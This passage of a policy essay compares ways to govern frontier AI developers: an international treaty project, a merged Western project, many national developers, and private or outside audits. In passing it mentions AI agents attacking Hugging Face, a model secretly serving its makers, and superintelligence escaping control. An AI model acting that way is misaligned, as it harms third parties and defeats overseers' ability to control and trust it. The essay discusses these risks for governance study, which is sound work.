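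To attract outsiders, the treaty would offer any country that stopped training frontier models cheap but restricted access, a promise that nobody would use AI against its sovereignty, and part of a 10 per cent share of the project reserved for such countries. Half of that share would be divided equally among them and half by population. If every country took part, China, with about 17 per cent of the world's people, would receive slightly less than 1 per cent of the project. It could buy more and become a member, but it would be very unlikely to give up its own frontier developers for a small minority vote in an American-led organisation. The project could therefore unite America's allies without ending the race with China.

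It might even speed up that race. MacAskill wants training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, because a big lead would leave time to slow down at the dangerous moments, and he accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. People make the same argument for a national lead, but he applies it to an alliance.

No such treaty is close to agreement, and Trump opposes global control of AI. MacAskill thinks leaders would be much more willing to agree to one if they believed that AI was about to improve itself very rapidly. Allies would then have strong bargaining tools, including the Dutch machines needed to make the most advanced chips.

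### One merged project

A country could instead combine its own developers, or an alliance could combine all its members' developers under one leader. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Hadshar and Tom Davidson, finds that the effects of such a merger on racing and theft are surprisingly unclear.

Merging the companies would end the race among them, though teams inside the merged project might still compete. It would also end some useful rivalry. Competing companies examine one another's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible, and they have a reason to make safer products if customers can tell the difference. Regulation could limit the harmful racing without a merger.

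Merging the West's developers into one project could lengthen or shorten the West's lead over China. With all the West's computing power, the project might build a longer lead and so have more time for safety. But China might respond by merging its own developers, and do it faster. Bureaucracy might also slow the Western project. Even with a longer lead, a government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China would find it politically harder to pause at the crucial time.

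Merging projects could also make models either easier or harder to steal. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more government help, but it would be a more tempting target, and spies would target it earlier. A very large project could also have more people and buildings to protect than several small ones. Hadshar and Davidson suspect that a merger would do more to keep models from terrorists than from China, which has the means and the motive to keep trying.

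Hadshar and Davidson's main objection to a merger is that it would concentrate power. Today an engineer at Google might notice that a rival's model secretly serves its makers' interests, and Google would gain by exposing it. After a merger, few outsiders would have the expertise to notice, and the project would have no commercial need to sell its best systems. It would also be much closer to the government than any single company is now. All this would make it easier for a small group to seize power and keep it. To reduce this risk, the project could let private companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, or its founders could limit its legal powers, but a project that became powerful enough could abandon these safeguards. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a merger would probably do more harm than good, though they stress how uncertain they are.

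The forum post *AI centralization and the One Ring* deliberately presents only the case against concentrated power, but it concedes that safety standards may be harder to keep high with many separate developers. MacAskill goes further and tentatively thinks a monopoly is the best feasible course, provided that several democracies control it, because each would insist on protection from the others. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such protection would survive once a project had enormous power. Whether one country or several control the project matters less to people outside the alliance, since either way they would depend on one supplier that they don't control.

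A merger would also be expensive. OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth more than a trillion dollars, and the 5 per cent stakes discussed in 2026 would be far too small to give the US government control.

### Many developers tied to many states

Governments are already trying to spread AI technology through sovereign AI programmes. If ten countries had frontier developers, no foreign government could cut off the others' access with a letter. A state that abused its models would face other states with comparable models, and more experts would be able to check each developer's claims.

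In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, adding teams can raise the risk of disaster. When teams know nothing about anyone's capability, enmity is low at 0.25 and the range of capabilities is the same as before, two teams choose complete safety. Four teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and run a 50 per cent chance of disaster, and with eight teams the chance is 75 per cent. Enmity is the same in each case, but with more teams, each has a smaller chance of winning safely and so has less to lose by taking risks.

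That calculation assumes that the newcomers are as likely to win as the established teams. Most sovereign programmes are so far behind that they add little to the race and do little to free their countries from American and Chinese models. They would have to catch up to spread power, and that would make the race more dangerous. Cost will probably keep their number small. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade if present trends continue. Other democracies might be able to afford that only together, in what he calls an "Airbus for AGI".

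More developers would also give thieves more targets, and a thief would need to breach only the least secure one. Any agreement to slow AI development would need more signatories. Two countries need only one channel to warn each other of incidents, while ten would need 45 if each pair had its own, though a shared alert system could replace them. Accountability would improve in one way, because more people would live under the government that controls the AI they use, but it would not improve for people in the many countries without a developer.

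### National developers under outside checks

The remaining option is to leave companies and their home governments in place but let others, such as private regulators, check them. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published shortly before he joined the Trump administration, Dean Ball says there is currently no path to global regulation of advanced AI. He wants the United States to build a system at home that other countries could adopt, and argues that private bodies work across borders more easily than governments do.

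Under his scheme, a government commission licenses private bodies that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry. A developer may choose one of these bodies, which sets safety standards and audits the developer every year. A developer that passes is protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models, but loses that protection if it behaves recklessly or deceitfully. It remains liable for what its systems do when it runs them itself, so passing the audit would not have protected OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

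Companies might all choose the most lenient regulator. Ball answers that the commission could cancel a negligent regulator's licence, and every company it had certified would immediately lose its protection from lawsuits, so a careful company would avoid a regulator with careless clients. But this threat weakens as a regulator grows. If one regulator certified OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, officials would hesitate to expose all three to lawsuits because of one company's failure.

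Ball designed the scheme for American states or the federal government, and his argument about borders takes up little of the paper. Shipping offers some support for it, since many countries authorise private classification societies, such as Lloyd's Register in London, to inspect ships that fly their flags. But an Italian society had certified the tanker *Erika* before it broke up off Brittany in 1999. A foreign government might trust a private AI regulator more than it trusts the US Commerce Department, but only if the regulator could publish bad news about an American company without losing its American licence.

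California has tried a weaker version. A 2025 draft of its Senate Bill 813 would have given certified developers a legal shield much like Ball's. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote his paper. The version Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 has no such shield. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a developer's liability, and no company has to have one. A companion law requires auditors to register and forbids them to check work in which they have a financial interest.

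California's agency must let companies reuse audits they commissioned for substantially similar rules, including those of the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, once someone has checked for gaps. This clause may be the most useful part of the state's AI auditing laws for cooperation between countries, because if a European or Japanese agency adopted it too, one audit could serve several governments without a treaty. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports, however, that the software industry's trade association said the laws could add to fragmentation, while OpenAI supported them.

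Evaluators working inside AI companies could see more than an auditor who checks once a year. Governor Newsom asked experts to advise by 16 November on placing California's verifiers in frontier laboratories, and Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators. If those evaluators came from several countries, a foreign government could rely on people it had helped to choose. An international group would also be harder for one government or company to silence.

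American law is currently an obstacle to using foreign evaluators. An order like that of June 2026 would shut out a British or Japanese evaluator the same day. Some evaluators might also be spies. Nuclear inspection agreements address that risk by letting a country reject particular inspectors while still accepting inspection. An AI agreement could do the same, and could start with allies. It is hard to imagine Chinese evaluators working in San Francisco or American ones in Hangzhou at present, so checks between the two rivals might have to start with people from a third country, such as Singapore.

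### How the choice depends on the danger

People who disagree about these alternatives often disagree mainly about how dangerous AI is. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, start from a very high estimate. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and regard human extinction as the default result of building superintelligence soon. They compare four scenarios and rate the risks of each by their own judgement:

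| Scenario | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world builds an "off switch" and later halts frontier AI | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| A US national project seeks control of AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Private companies continue under light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| States threaten to sabotage each other's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

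The off switch would be the laws, institutions and technical means to stop dangerous AI anywhere. Barnett and Scher think most governments should want it even if they never expect to use it. A halt might last decades. They leave open what would follow, but mention a single collaborative project like CERN as one possibility.

Anyone who accepts these ratings will prefer the halt, but its drawbacks matter more as the assumed danger falls. Suppose a halt would remove four-fifths of the risk of catastrophe, and that losing decades of AI's benefits is as bad as a 10 per cent risk of that catastrophe. The halt is then worthwhile only if the risk without it is above 12.5 per cent. These figures are only an example, and they assume that countries could agree on a halt and enforce it. Barnett and Scher say that readers may disagree with them on this point.

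Barnett and Scher's other assumptions also affect the choice. They expect any country's superintelligence to escape control, so it hardly matters to them who wins. If researchers could reliably make AI do what its developers intend, the winner would matter a great deal, and a project run by several democracies would look much better than one run by a single government. Barnett and Scher also doubt that defences will keep up with AI-assisted weapons. If defences did keep up, having many developers in many countries would be less dangerous, and the fear of concentrated power would be a stronger reason to prefer it.

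If AI is as dangerous as the highest estimates suggest, who owns the developers matters less than whether every government can stop those on its territory. A halt requires national ties that give governments this power, and inspectors who can confirm that other countries have stopped.

### Which harms each alternative would reduce

| Alternative | Accountability | Security against theft | Hold over rivals | Feasibility |
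|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer loyal to no state | Only to owners and customers | Weak, without state protection | None | Close to none |
| International project | To member governments, chiefly Washington in MacAskill's plan | Strong safeguards, but more people with secrets | Strong over members, weak over China | Low without a serious scare |
| One merged project | To one government or alliance | More resources, but a bigger target | Ends the race at home, may speed it up abroad | Low, and very costly |
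| Many developers, many states | Each to its own state | As good as the weakest developer's | None, and more competitors | Already under way, but few can reach the frontier |
| National developers under outside checks | To the home state and to outside evaluators | Much as now, with some added risk from evaluators | Only over rivals that accept the same checks | Highest, with parts already in law |

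Outside checks address the harm to safety cooperation most directly, because they would give foreigners evidence that doesn't come from the developer or its government. They could also reduce fragmentation if several countries accepted the same audits. They would do less to change a developer's priorities, although a company would have a reason not to rush tests if it expected evaluators to report it. They also wouldn't stop the US and Chinese governments from cutting off foreign customers.

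More developers in more countries would reduce that last danger, but would also make the race more crowded and probably increase fragmentation. An international project could reduce the danger for its members and weaken the influence of any one nation's interests. However, members would have to accept slower decisions and share secrets, and outsiders might face a stronger bloc than before. A merged national project would worsen most of the harms that critics attribute to national ties. It would reduce racing at home and might improve security, but laws that bind every developer in the country could provide much of both benefits.

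Outside checks are therefore the best place to start unless the danger is high enough to justify a halt. They also wouldn't rule out an international project later, since evaluators who had worked together inside several companies would know what such a project needed. Their main weakness is that the home government can send the evaluators away. An agreement among allies not to apply export orders to accredited evaluators would remove much of this risk, and the United States would give up very little by joining it.
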